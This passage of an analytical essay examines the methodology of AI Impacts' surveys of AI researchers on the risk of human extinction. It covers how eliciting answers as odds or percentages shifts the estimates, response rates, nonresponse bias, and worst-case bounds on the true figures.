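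Karger's team then repeated the survey without the rarest examples. Several people chose the lowest number on whichever list they received. He could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or wanted to say that the risk was very low. In either case, the 1 in 30 million figure depends partly on which examples the institute chose.

The number is also hard to defend. If humanity had a 1 in 15 million chance of dying out by 2100, and the risk stayed at that level, it would be expected to last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. Few of the graduates can have meant this, so the second survey did not reveal a true belief that answering in percentages had obscured.

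People connect words such as "very unlikely" only loosely with numbers. A probability of 2% is close to the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100, but expressed as 1 in 50 it sounds quite likely compared with the odds of being struck by lightning. Karger mentioned a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the probability at about 15%.

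Percentages are awkward for risks below 1% because they need decimals, so *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as 3 in every 10,000 people. However, it warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. That advice is for people who read probabilities, but people who write them may have similar trouble, because X has no upper limit and adding another zero takes no effort.

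Examples can also raise an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the odds of dying from lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and he said the correct figure was around 1 in 50,000. The example had raised her estimate at least fourteenfold and brought it closer to the correct figure. Karger added that nobody yet knows whether examples make such forecasts more accurate on average.

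### Would AI researchers react in the same way?

In the percentage format, the graduates' median for AI extinction fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and experts (3%). Karger thinks this should make people hesitate to trust any of the three, since one of these groups later gave a very different answer. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several replies on behalf of AI researchers.

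Grace first considers rounding. A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, but probably not 5. She would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but she points out that this makes no difference to the median and hardly any to the mean.

This reply is stronger than the graduates' result might suggest, because a median can fall sharply even if almost half of the respondents keep their original answers. Suppose 51 of 100 people answer 2% or less and the other 49 answer 5% or more. If the 51 switch to 1 in 30 million and the 49 don't change their answers, the median drops to 1 in 30 million, while the mean falls by at most about one percentage point. So the median's fall from 2% could have come entirely from people who first answered 0, 1 or 2%, as Grace's account would predict.

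The other risk in the table, extinction from any cause, is harder for her to explain. Its median started at 5% and fell just as far. Unless almost exactly half of the sample had first answered below 5%, some of those who wrote 5% or more must later have chosen tiny odds.

How much question format could change the median for AI researchers depends on how many of them gave answers near it. On the outcome question in 2023, 42% gave an extremely bad result less than a 5% chance. Even if all of them meant one in a million, the median would still be 5%. But another 20% gave at least 5% and less than 10%, and if two in five of these also meant something tiny, the median would fall to near zero. Grace's argument shows that rounding alone would not produce so many answers of 5%, but some people may still write 5% as a polite way of saying "very unlikely".

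She also asks whether 10% means less than 2%, and what 50% means, if 5% really means less than 1%. At least 41% of the people who received the general wording answered 10% or more. She argues that it would be strange if many researchers truly believed the risk was above 10% but hardly any believed it was about 5%.

The high answers keep the mean from falling far, even if the low answers are exaggerated. If everyone who answered the general wording with less than 10% had written at most 5% and really meant zero, the mean would fall from 16.2% to about 13%. For it to fall to a fraction of a percent, nearly all the people who wrote 20% or 50% would also have to be mistaken about their own views. Some of them may be, since a person who writes 50% may only mean that he has no idea, and Khan's 15% was meant to be reassuring. It is much less believable that almost all of them are mistaken.

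The point about a gap around 5% is weaker. Researchers can split into those who take the danger seriously and those who think it absurd, with few in between, and the true distribution would then have the gap that Grace finds strange.

She also replies that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about AI should have come across such examples and given lower numbers. But in the survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave numbers that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher. Grace and colleagues make the same argument in their paper.

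The comparison is only suggestive, because people who already worry about the risk may think about it more, and those who dismiss it have little reason to spend time on it. People can also follow the AI debate for years without getting any practice with small probabilities, such as the chance of being killed by lightning.

A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute gives Grace better support. It brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly about AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Even the sceptics' estimate, which is very low by the standards of this debate, is 30,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million.

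Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report something similar from the tournament itself, where four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either experts or superforecasters. People who keep the same estimate through months of argument would probably not change it after reading a list of examples, although nobody has tested this with them. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey probably have far less settled views.

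Grace notes that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that answers given as odds would not necessarily be more reliable even if the effect were common. She is right about reliability, given what happened when Karger's team changed the list. But if people base their answers on the scale they see, the same doubt applies to percentages. She defends the 5% against the claim that the true belief is 1 in 30 million, but her reply cannot show that respondents had a definite number in mind before they saw the question.

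Grace and colleagues suggest that their respondents' expertise and mathematical training might reduce the effect. That seems likely, but the same training did not prevent a 69-year gap between their answers about tasks and about occupations. Even if researchers were a thousand times less sensitive than the graduates, the change of format would still divide their median by about 600, from 5% to 1 in 12,000.

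### An experiment on AI researchers

Anyone who can reach enough AI researchers can easily settle this question by randomly assigning them to four groups and asking every group the general extinction question.

| | No examples | Examples of rare and common events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage, decimals allowed | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "1 in X" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of odds alone, and comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of the examples. The list should include common events, such as rolling a five with a die, so that it doesn't suggest that the right answer is tiny. Another group could receive a list without the rarest events, as in Karger's follow-up. Each person would answer only once, so nobody could take a second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

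The groups would not have to be large. The test could compare the share of each group that answers below 1 in 1,000. With 300 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is at most about 4 percentage points, and an effect like the one on the graduates would change the share by far more. Each of the three extinction questions drew more than 650 answers in 2023, so AI Impacts could include such a test in a regular round of its survey.

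This would show how much the format matters, but not which format gives better answers. To test that, Karger proposes asking about rare events whose frequency is on record, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and checking which format brings people's answers closest to the recorded frequency. He concedes that the results may not carry over to questions about AI, where there are no past cases to count. Intermediate questions might help, such as how likely lightning will be to kill a random person fifty years from now, for which the record is a weaker guide.

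The survey already asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and it would be useful to put that question to all four groups as well. Karger wonders whether people's views about what to do change along with their estimates. If researchers who say 1 in 12,000 want as much safety research as those who say 5%, their estimates would be a poor measure of how seriously they take the risk.

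Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI researchers. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for future research. In September 2024 Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment on low and medium probabilities. The first few hundred forecasts suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this pattern would hold up.

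The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the general extinction question with ranges to choose from instead of an empty field. But the high answers provide almost no evidence about the effect of the ranges, because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, the question described progress with the extra word "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed since the 2023 wave.

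## Who did not answer, and what is known about them?

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take part in its survey, and nobody has asked them how likely they think extinction is. Compared with respondents, they were more likely to work in industry, to have at least 1,000 citations and to be women. Among respondents, these traits were associated with only small differences in answers about extinction. That is mildly reassuring, but two researchers with the same job and publication record can have opposite views about AI.

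Unit nonresponse means not taking a survey at all, and item nonresponse means skipping a question or dropping out after starting. Item nonresponse was very low in 2023, so almost all the doubt concerns people who never started.

### Invitations, reminders and payment

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors but had working email addresses for only 18,459, so about 15% never had a chance to answer. People who had recently changed jobs are probably overrepresented in this group, since old addresses stop working.

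Everyone else received an email with a private link, which made it harder for enthusiasts to pass the survey on to like-minded colleagues. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, which could have attracted people already concerned about it. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and its median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in ESPAI. Self-selection probably explains a large part of the difference.

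AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent most of the invitations on 15 October 2023, and sent four reminders before closing the survey on 24 October. In 2022, the response rate was 8–9% before several of the reminders and about 17% afterwards, so roughly half of the respondents answered only after those reminders. Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as the best available stand-ins for people who never respond. If late respondents gave lower probabilities of extinction than early respondents, nonrespondents would probably give lower ones too.

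AI Impacts ran a pilot before deciding to pay respondents. It put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group had a substantially higher response rate. AI Impacts then offered everyone, including the unpaid pilot group, $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. The two pilot groups therefore had different offers only from 11 to 15 October.

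Payment should reduce bias because it gives people a reason to take part even if the subject does not interest them. Comparing the pilot's paid and unpaid respondents is one way to check this. If the unpaid respondents gave higher probabilities of extinction, interest in the subject would be raising the results, but the groups were too small to reveal anything but a large effect. Even with 150 respondents in each group, the standard error of the difference between their mean answers would be about 2.7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 4 or 5.

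A larger payment might not bring in many more people. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter, lilly, suggested inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. lilly found that hard to believe and asked whether the drop was statistically significant. AI Impacts' later FAQ still suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see how far their answers differ, so AI Impacts does not seem to regard the $100 trial as conclusive.

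lilly also argued that a response rate of 15% is simply too low to rule out serious bias, and pointed out that leading medical journals generally expect surveys to reach 60% or more. Grace and colleagues compare their survey with others of its kind. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%, and a survey of life scientists that reached 15.7%. By that standard, 15% is unremarkable. But a normal response rate can still hide a large bias.

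### Skipped questions and dropouts

In 2023, 95% of all respondents answered one of the three extinction questions, whose wordings were randomly assigned. Critics sometimes overlook this random assignment and claim that only a handful of people answered.

People rarely skipped the questions they saw. Grace and colleagues found that, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-response and follow-up questions. Even the most skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90%. Everyone who saw the outcome question answered it, probably because the software would not let them continue otherwise. Such a requirement prevents item nonresponse, but it forces people without an opinion to enter numbers or quit.

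About 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out before the extinction questions and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped them. The true median would then be the answer 45% of the way up the list of recorded answers, ordered from lowest to highest, and that answer is 5%, the same as the reported median.

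This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished, according to Grace and colleagues. Most of the others probably left early, since the outcome question got only 559 answers. If respondents had to answer it to continue, as in 2023, about 179 of the 202 people who did not finish left before answering it. These people can hardly have left because of the extinction questions, which came much later, but the outcome question itself may have put some of them off.

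The 95% also leaves out people who opened the questionnaire and closed it without answering anything. AI Impacts puts them at around 15% of those who looked at the questions, which would be about 490 people in 2023. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction, so many of them had probably left before reaching it. Their answers would have changed the results much only if nearly all of them had leaned the same way. If all of them had given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share of answers below 5% on the outcome question would rise from 42% to about 51%, just enough to pull the median below 5%.

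Grace also argues from the low dropout rate that if many people avoided the survey because they expected questions about existential risk, many others should have quit when they came across such questions unexpectedly. This is a reasonable point, but quitting a survey is a different decision from not starting one. Someone who has spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 for it has good reason to put up with a question that seems silly, whereas someone deciding whether to open an email has not yet put in any time.

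### Which groups were less likely to respond?

Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up public information about their gender, region, citations, employer and the year they started their PhD, guessing where necessary. They express each group's response rate as a share of the overall rate of 15%.

| Group | Share of the overall rate | Approximate response rate | Answers about extreme risk | Likely effect on the result |
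|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | 9% | same median as academics (5%) | very small |
| Women | 66% | 10% | less extreme, for both good and bad outcomes | slightly too high |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% | 10% | almost the same as everyone's | very small |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% | 13% | median of 10%, compared with 5% in North America and Europe | slightly too low |

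The figure for women is the least precise. Only about one in ten people in the two samples were women, so it rests on a few dozen respondents at most and could easily be off by ten percentage points. Women's lower response rate also has little effect on the overall mean. If women were a tenth of the people invited, they would be between 6% and 7% of the respondents. Even if their mean answer were 10 points lower than the men's, weighting them correctly would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a point.

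Grace and colleagues give the response rate for people in Asia but the answers for people who got their undergraduate degree there. The two groups overlap, though many researchers who studied in Asia now work elsewhere. If both figures apply to the same people, a survey that represented them in proportion to their numbers would find a slightly higher risk, whereas critics usually suspect it would find a lower one. The effect would be small, because the median answer for "extremely bad" on the outcome question was 5% in every region.

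lilly suspected that respondents were younger and less well paid than nonrespondents, and more likely to be academics. The data on industry and citations fit this, but they do not suggest that the difference inflated the estimates. AI Impacts lists the share of each senior group who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For all respondents it was 57.8%.

| Measure of seniority | Broadest group | Middle group | Most senior group |
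|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 62.3% (100 or more) | 59.0% (1,000 or more) | 56.3% (10,000 or more) |
| Start of PhD | 58.8% (by 2018) | 58.5% (by 2013) | 54.7% (by 2003) |
| Years in current field | 54.4% (5 or more) | 51.4% (10 or more) | 48.0% (20 or more) |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. This is true when seniority is measured by citations, since the 1,000-citation group was slightly above the overall figure. Experience in the field had a clearer effect. Fewer than half of those with twenty years or more gave at least 5%, so their median was below 5%. If they were also less likely to respond, the survey overstates concern among researchers as a whole. But this could hardly change the main result, because the median would still be 5% even if every researcher answered like those with at least ten years in their field.

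Grace and colleagues write in the published version of their paper that most groups responded at similar rates. But industry researchers, a large group in machine learning, were about 40% less likely to respond than the average author.

Joshua, another commenter on the forum, wanted to see the results reweighted to correct for such differences. Reweighting gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, such as industry researchers. Since the groups answered so similarly, this would change the medians very little. It also assumes that respondents and nonrespondents within each group think alike, which cannot be checked from the data. If only the industry researchers who worry about AI responded, reweighting would count them more heavily and make the bias worse.

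### Did people recognize the organizers?

A vague invitation does not help much if recipients recognize the organizers. The emails named some of the organizers and their affiliations, including AI Impacts and the University of Oxford, and linked to earlier ESPAI results. Grace and colleagues concede that recognition has become more likely because those results attracted much attention.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that recognition had little effect. The links led to pages that did not emphasize extinction. In the 2024 wave, four respondents mentioned Grace's first name in their comments, and two of them wrote that they knew her. This is only a lower limit on how many people recognized her, since most people who recognize an organizer have no reason to mention it, and the count covers only people who took part.

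In 2022, Grace also varied the logos and affiliations in the invitation. The logos included those of AI Impacts, the University of Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. All the combinations of logos got response rates of 8–9%. Response rates varied more between affiliations, but in no sensible pattern, with Oxford alone doing especially well and Oxford together with its Future of Humanity Institute especially badly. Grace does not claim that this was a careful experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. A logo could also bias the answers without changing the response rate, by attracting worried researchers and putting off an equal number of sceptical ones.

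The comparison between regions is better evidence on whether recognition of AI Impacts drew worried people into the survey. The median probability of extinction was 5% among North American respondents and 10% among people who had studied in Asia. If recognition had drawn in worried people, the North American median should have been higher, because AI Impacts is based in California and American researchers are more likely to have heard of it than those in Asia. The first wave, in 2016, is also evidence against this effect. Hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, but the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2023.

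### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' best answer to the charge of bias is that few respondents had a particular interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five options ranging from "very little" to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". On a similar question about when such machines would arrive, 7.6% did.

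AI Impacts uses the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on existential risk from AI, since nearly all of them would presumably call it a particular interest. Grace thinks these people are probably more likely to take part. Some wrote to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But they are too few to explain why more than half of the respondents gave at least 5%.

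She then looks only at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, and few of them would have known AI Impacts. Their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%, so the headline figure does not depend on enthusiasts, or even on people with a moderate interest.

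This is a strong reply to the suspicion that worried activists flooded the survey. It is a much weaker reply to nonresponse in general because, like the 10.3%, it only describes people who responded. For example, a researcher who considers all talk of superhuman machines science fiction may well give the subject very little thought, put the risk near zero, and ignore an email about the future of AI. If most such researchers ignored the survey, the respondents who had thought little about the subject would be unusually open-minded about it, and their median would be a poor guide to the views of nonrespondents who had also thought little about it.

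The answers also provide some evidence that nonrespondents might be less worried. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% on the extinction questions for people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If interest makes people both more worried and more likely to respond, nonrespondents would give lower answers on average. This evidence is weak because both groups had a median of 5% on the outcome question, and worry may have caused the interest.

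A table in the 2024 preprint that suggests a much stronger link must contain an error. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table in the preprint gives both groups a median of 5% for that outcome. At least half of each group therefore answered 5% or less, so 71% cannot have answered more than 10%. The anonymized responses would be a better source for measuring how interest affects the answers.

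Researchers might also respond because they are excited about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It is hard to tell how this would affect the extinction figures, because someone who believes in rapid progress may see more danger in it or may expect it to go well. Among the 68% of respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and among the rest the share must have been about 78%. Overrepresenting people who expect good outcomes would therefore make the survey understate the concern.

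### Declining because of an opinion

In 2024, AI Impacts included a link where people who did not want to take part could quickly explain why. Only 12 people used it. Two of them said they declined partly because they did not want the results to support calls to slow down AI, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of what one reply called "systemic problems".

Two out of twelve is 17%, but with so few replies the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 48%. Even that range assumes that the twelve were a random sample of the people who declined, which they surely were not, since most people who ignore a survey also ignore a request to explain why. Grace mentions 10% of nonrespondents as a possible figure but doubts that it is even that high. She also points out that "don't have time" is ambiguous, since some people who gave that reason might have found 15 minutes for a subject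 they cared about.

These few cases suggest that nonresponse pushes the published estimates up. People who stay away because they think the survey exaggerates long-term risks would probably have given low answers, while safety researchers are eager to respond. The size of the effect depends on how many people stay away for this reason, and twelve replies are too few to estimate that.

Personal impressions don't help much either. lilly mentioned a computer science professor, sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, who thought the results did not match what colleagues said in private. Another commenter replied that the results broadly matched his own impression of academic opinion. Grace asked why such impressions should be less biased than the survey. People mostly hear the views of colleagues they choose to talk to, so their impressions come from an even more selective sample than the survey's.

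### Researchers who never got an invitation

Some of the most relevant people are probably missing because the leading AI companies publish less at the six venues, as Portfolio notes of the 2024 wave. These people were never on the invitation list, so they don't count as nonrespondents. A higher response rate would give a more accurate picture only of the people who still publish. In 2023, industry researchers were also less likely to respond when invited, so company staff may be missing for both reasons.

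Nobody knows how much this affects the results. In 2023, respondents from industry and academia had the same median answer about extinction, but "industry" includes many firms that do not build the most advanced systems. SMARTmania's article on the video interviews with laboratory employees reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at roughly one half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But the makers of the series found interviewees through their own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some people at these companies are very worried, but not what their colleagues think on average.

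### "Half of AI researchers"

News reports and papers often present the respondents' views as those of AI researchers in general. According to the teaser for Portfolio's article, half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or loss of power. The article itself is more careful and gives the response rate. The teaser's figure is based on 51% of 1,489 people, or about 760 respondents, which is less than 4% of the 19,874 addresses that AI Impacts wrote to. It would be just as wrong to conclude that only 4% of researchers think so, since the views of those who did not answer are unknown.

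*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of possible dangers from AI, makes the same mistake when it states that AI researchers estimate a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. This figure was the mean answer of the 655 people who received the hundred-year wording in 2023, and the question also covered severe disempowerment.

Even the organizers don't always distinguish their respondents from AI researchers as a whole. In an appendix to their preprint, Grace and colleagues claim "robust evidence" that the majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. They base this on similar answers across different questions, survey waves and regions, and across academia and industry. These comparisons are all among respondents. They are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single question or a single part of the sample, but they would look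 much the same if worried researchers in every group were more likely to respond.

Pollsters also write about "half of voters" after hearing from a small fraction of the people they contacted, but they can check their methods against election results and correct them. Nobody has ever counted the views of all AI researchers, so a claim about the whole field depends on the assumption that nonrespondents hold views similar to respondents'. Writers should at least tell readers how many people did not respond, which takes little space. SMARTmania, for example, gives the mean and median for 2024 and then adds that about a tenth of the people contacted had replied.

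## How strong would nonresponse bias have to be to change the result?

A mild nonresponse bias would be enough to change the median answer, but only an extreme one would mean that hardly any researchers were worried. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the outcome question was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median among everyone contacted would have been lower if researchers who gave at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others. But even if those who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to respond, they would make up about a quarter of everyone contacted.

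Calculating such figures takes only simple arithmetic, but how much we can learn from them depends on what we assume about the people who did not answer.

### Assuming nothing about the missing answers

The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with no assumption at all about missing data and working out every value that a population figure could have. The limits of that range are known as worst-case bounds. If a share *f* of the contacted people respond and their mean answer is *m*, the mean for everyone must lie between

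*f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × 0 and *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × 100

In 2023 the response rate was 15% and the mean answer to the general wording was 16.2%, so the bounds are:

0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 0 ≈ 2.4%

0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 100 ≈ 87.4%

The mean would equal the lower bound only if all of the roughly 15,700 nonrespondents would have answered 0%, and the upper bound only if they would all have answered 100%. Both are implausible, but the survey alone cannot rule them out. Inviting more people would not narrow the bounds, because the distance between them always equals the share who did not respond, here 85 points. In 2024, with a response rate of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, the bounds were wider, at 1.8% and 91.8%.

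When fewer than half of the people respond, the true median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the nonrespondents are the majority and it's possible that they would all have answered 0% or all have answered 100%. Even with the 60% response rate that leading medical journals expect, the true median could be anywhere between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the respondents' answers. For the general wording in 2023, the lower limit would be 5% or less and the upper limit at least 19%. AI Impacts would have needed a response rate of about 87% to prove, without any assumption, that half of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

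Of the 2,704 people who answered the outcome question in 2023, 37.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is about 1,020 published researchers, which puts the lower bound at 5.5% of everyone AI Impacts reached. If they meant roughly what they wrote, some people who work in AI take the danger seriously, whatever the other 94.5% think. Grace wanted to check the belief that nobody in the field does, and the response rate hardly matters for that purpose.

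A narrower range requires assumptions about the nonrespondents, and the stronger those assumptions are, the less credible the conclusion is. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

### If worried researchers respond more often

One fairly weak assumption is a limit on how much more often worried people respond. Suppose that researchers above some threshold, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe, are *k* times as likely to respond as those below it. Let *p* be the true share above the threshold and *r* the response rate of the people below it. Then *p* × *k* × *r* of the whole group respond from above the threshold and (1 − *p*) × *r* from below it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds among respondents:

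observed odds = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*) = *k* × true odds

The true odds are therefore the observed odds divided by *k*. This holds even if people on the same side of the threshold differ in how likely they are to respond, because *k* is the ratio of the two sides' average response rates.

On the outcome question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, so the observed odds were 57.8 / 42.2, or 1.37. If researchers who would give at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others (*k* = 1.37), the true odds are 1, and half of the contacted researchers are above the threshold. Suppose 500 of 1,000 researchers would give at least 5%. If 17.3% of them respond and 12.7% of the others do, the survey gets 87 answers from the first group and 63 from the second. The response rate is 15%, and 58% of the answers are 5% or more. A difference of less than five percentage points between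 the two groups' response rates is therefore enough to produce the published result from an even split.

Even less bias would change the 2024 result. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of the answers to the three extinction questions were 10% or higher, which gives odds of 1.04. With a response rate of 10%, this majority disappears if 10.2% of the worried researchers and 9.8% of the others responded. Chance alone could also explain the majority, since the standard error of a share based on 1,489 answers is 1.3 points.

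| Share of respondents who gave | Observed | If *k* = 1.5 | If *k* = 2 | If *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 5%, outcome question, 2023 | 57.8% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| at least 10%, outcome question, 2023 | 37.8% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| at least 10%, extinction wording with the lowest share, 2023 | 41.2% | 32% | 26% | 19% |
| at least 10%, all extinction wordings, 2024 | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |
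| at least 25%, all extinction wordings, 2024 | 26% | 19% | 15% | 10% |

The mean would also fall, but not close to zero. Suppose that 41% of the respondents who received the general wording in 2023 gave at least 10%, and that the rest averaged between 0% and 5%. If *k* is 2, the mean for everyone surveyed is between 10% and 12%, compared with 16.2% among respondents. If *k* is 3, it is between 7% and 10%.

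The bias could also go the other way, with *k* below 1. The true median answer to the outcome question would be 10% only if researchers with answers below 10% were 1.65 times as likely to respond as those with answers above it. A smaller bias than that would put the true median below 5%.

### Small correlations and large samples

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), gives a formula for the error in the mean. Let *R* be 1 for everyone who responds and 0 for everyone who doesn't. Leaving aside mistakes in the answers themselves, the gap between the respondents' mean and the mean of the whole group is exactly

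error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between *R* and people's opinions, *f* is the response rate, and σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the whole group. The gap equals the covariance of *R* and opinion divided by *f*. By the definition of correlation, that covariance is ρ × σ × √(*f* × (1 − *f*)), where the square root is the standard deviation of *R*. Dividing by *f* turns the square root into √((1 − *f*) / *f*), which gives the formula.

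Nobody knows σ for the whole group, but the respondents' 23 points can stand in for it. With a response rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.05, the error is

0.05 × √(0.85 / 0.15) × 23 ≈ 2.7 points

This is more than four times the standard error of about 0.6 points for the general wording. A correlation of 0.05 is so small that social scientists would often treat it as no relationship.

| Correlation | Error in the mean | Mean of everyone contacted | Mean of nonrespondents | Random sample with the same accuracy |
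|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 15.7% | 15.6% | about 1,760 people |
| 0.05 | 2.7 points | 13.5% | 13.0% | about 70 people |
| 0.10 | 5.5 points | 10.7% | 9.8% | about 18 people |

The last column shows how many randomly chosen researchers would give an equally accurate mean if all of them answered. This number, *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²), accounts only for the error from nonresponse. With a correlation of 0.05, the survey's thousands of answers estimate the mean no better than 70 answers from a perfect random sample. An error of 2.7 points hardly matters if the question is only whether the mean is nearer 15% or 1%. But the small standard errors in the published results are a poor guide to how accurate the mean is for all the researchers AI Impacts contacted.

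The correlation and *k* describe the same bias in different ways. Under the assumptions used above for the general wording, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a *k* of about 1.4 or 1.5 at the 10% threshold, and a correlation of 0.1 to a *k* of about 2.

The same correlation produces a larger error when the response rate is lower. At the 10% rate of the 2024 wave, a correlation of 0.05 would produce an error of about 3.5 points, compared with 1.8 points at 30%. Doubling the rate to 20% would remove only about a third of the error if the correlation stayed the same. The correlation might well change, though, since people who respond only for more money may be less interested in the subject.

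### How much selection is plausible?

A survey's response rate is a poor guide to its nonresponse bias. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008), by the survey methodologists Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, compared 59 studies that had a way to measure how respondents differed from nonrespondents, such as official records on both. Surveys with low response rates did not reliably have more bias, and bias could vary widely between results from the same survey. Bias depends on whether the thing being measured is related to people's reasons for taking part. A survey of AI researchers could therefore be accurate about their forecasts for truck driving but badly wrong about their forecasts for extinction.

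This weakens the argument that a 15% response rate is too low in itself, but it doesn't support the extinction results either, because there is no official record of what the nonrespondents think.

In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), lilly, the critic of the response rate, thought that serious bias was especially likely because the subject is so loaded. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked her how large the bias might be in numbers. He supposed that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. The share giving at least a 10% chance would then fall from the 40% found among respondents to a true figure of about 20%. He called this a significant revision, but one comparable to the survey's other sources of error.

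Christiano also found a threefold effect implausible, and would have been surprised even by a twofold one. Given the vague invitation and the payment, he saw no obvious way for views on risk to affect who responded that strongly. He also mentioned the piranha problem, which is that one outcome cannot have many large, independent causes. If views on AI risk doubled the response rate, many other opinions and habits presumably would too, and they cannot all have effects that large.

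He based his estimate on the measured differences in response rates between groups. Some groups were about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, so he suggested that the 40% might really be 30% or 50%. The formula gives nearly the same range, since dividing the odds by 1.5 lowers 40% to 31% and multiplying them by 1.5 raises it to 50%. lilly did not offer an estimate.

The figure of 1.5 slightly understates the largest difference in response rates. Industry researchers responded at 61% of the overall rate, so everyone else must have been at least 1.6 times as likely to respond. If a third of the invited authors worked in industry, the ratio would be almost 2. Still, a job can affect whether someone has time for a survey, while an opinion about extinction probably has less effect on whether people respond if they don't know the survey will ask about it.

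The most obvious indirect cause is interest in the future of AI, which might make people both more worried and more likely to respond. Suppose that half of all researchers are interested and respond twice as often as the rest, and that 60% of the interested and 30% of the others would give at least 10%. The resulting *k* is only 1.22, well below the twofold difference in response rates, because many people are interested but not worried, or worried but not interested. If the interested respond four times as often, *k* is 1.43. With those opinions, it could not exceed 1.83 even if only the interested responded.

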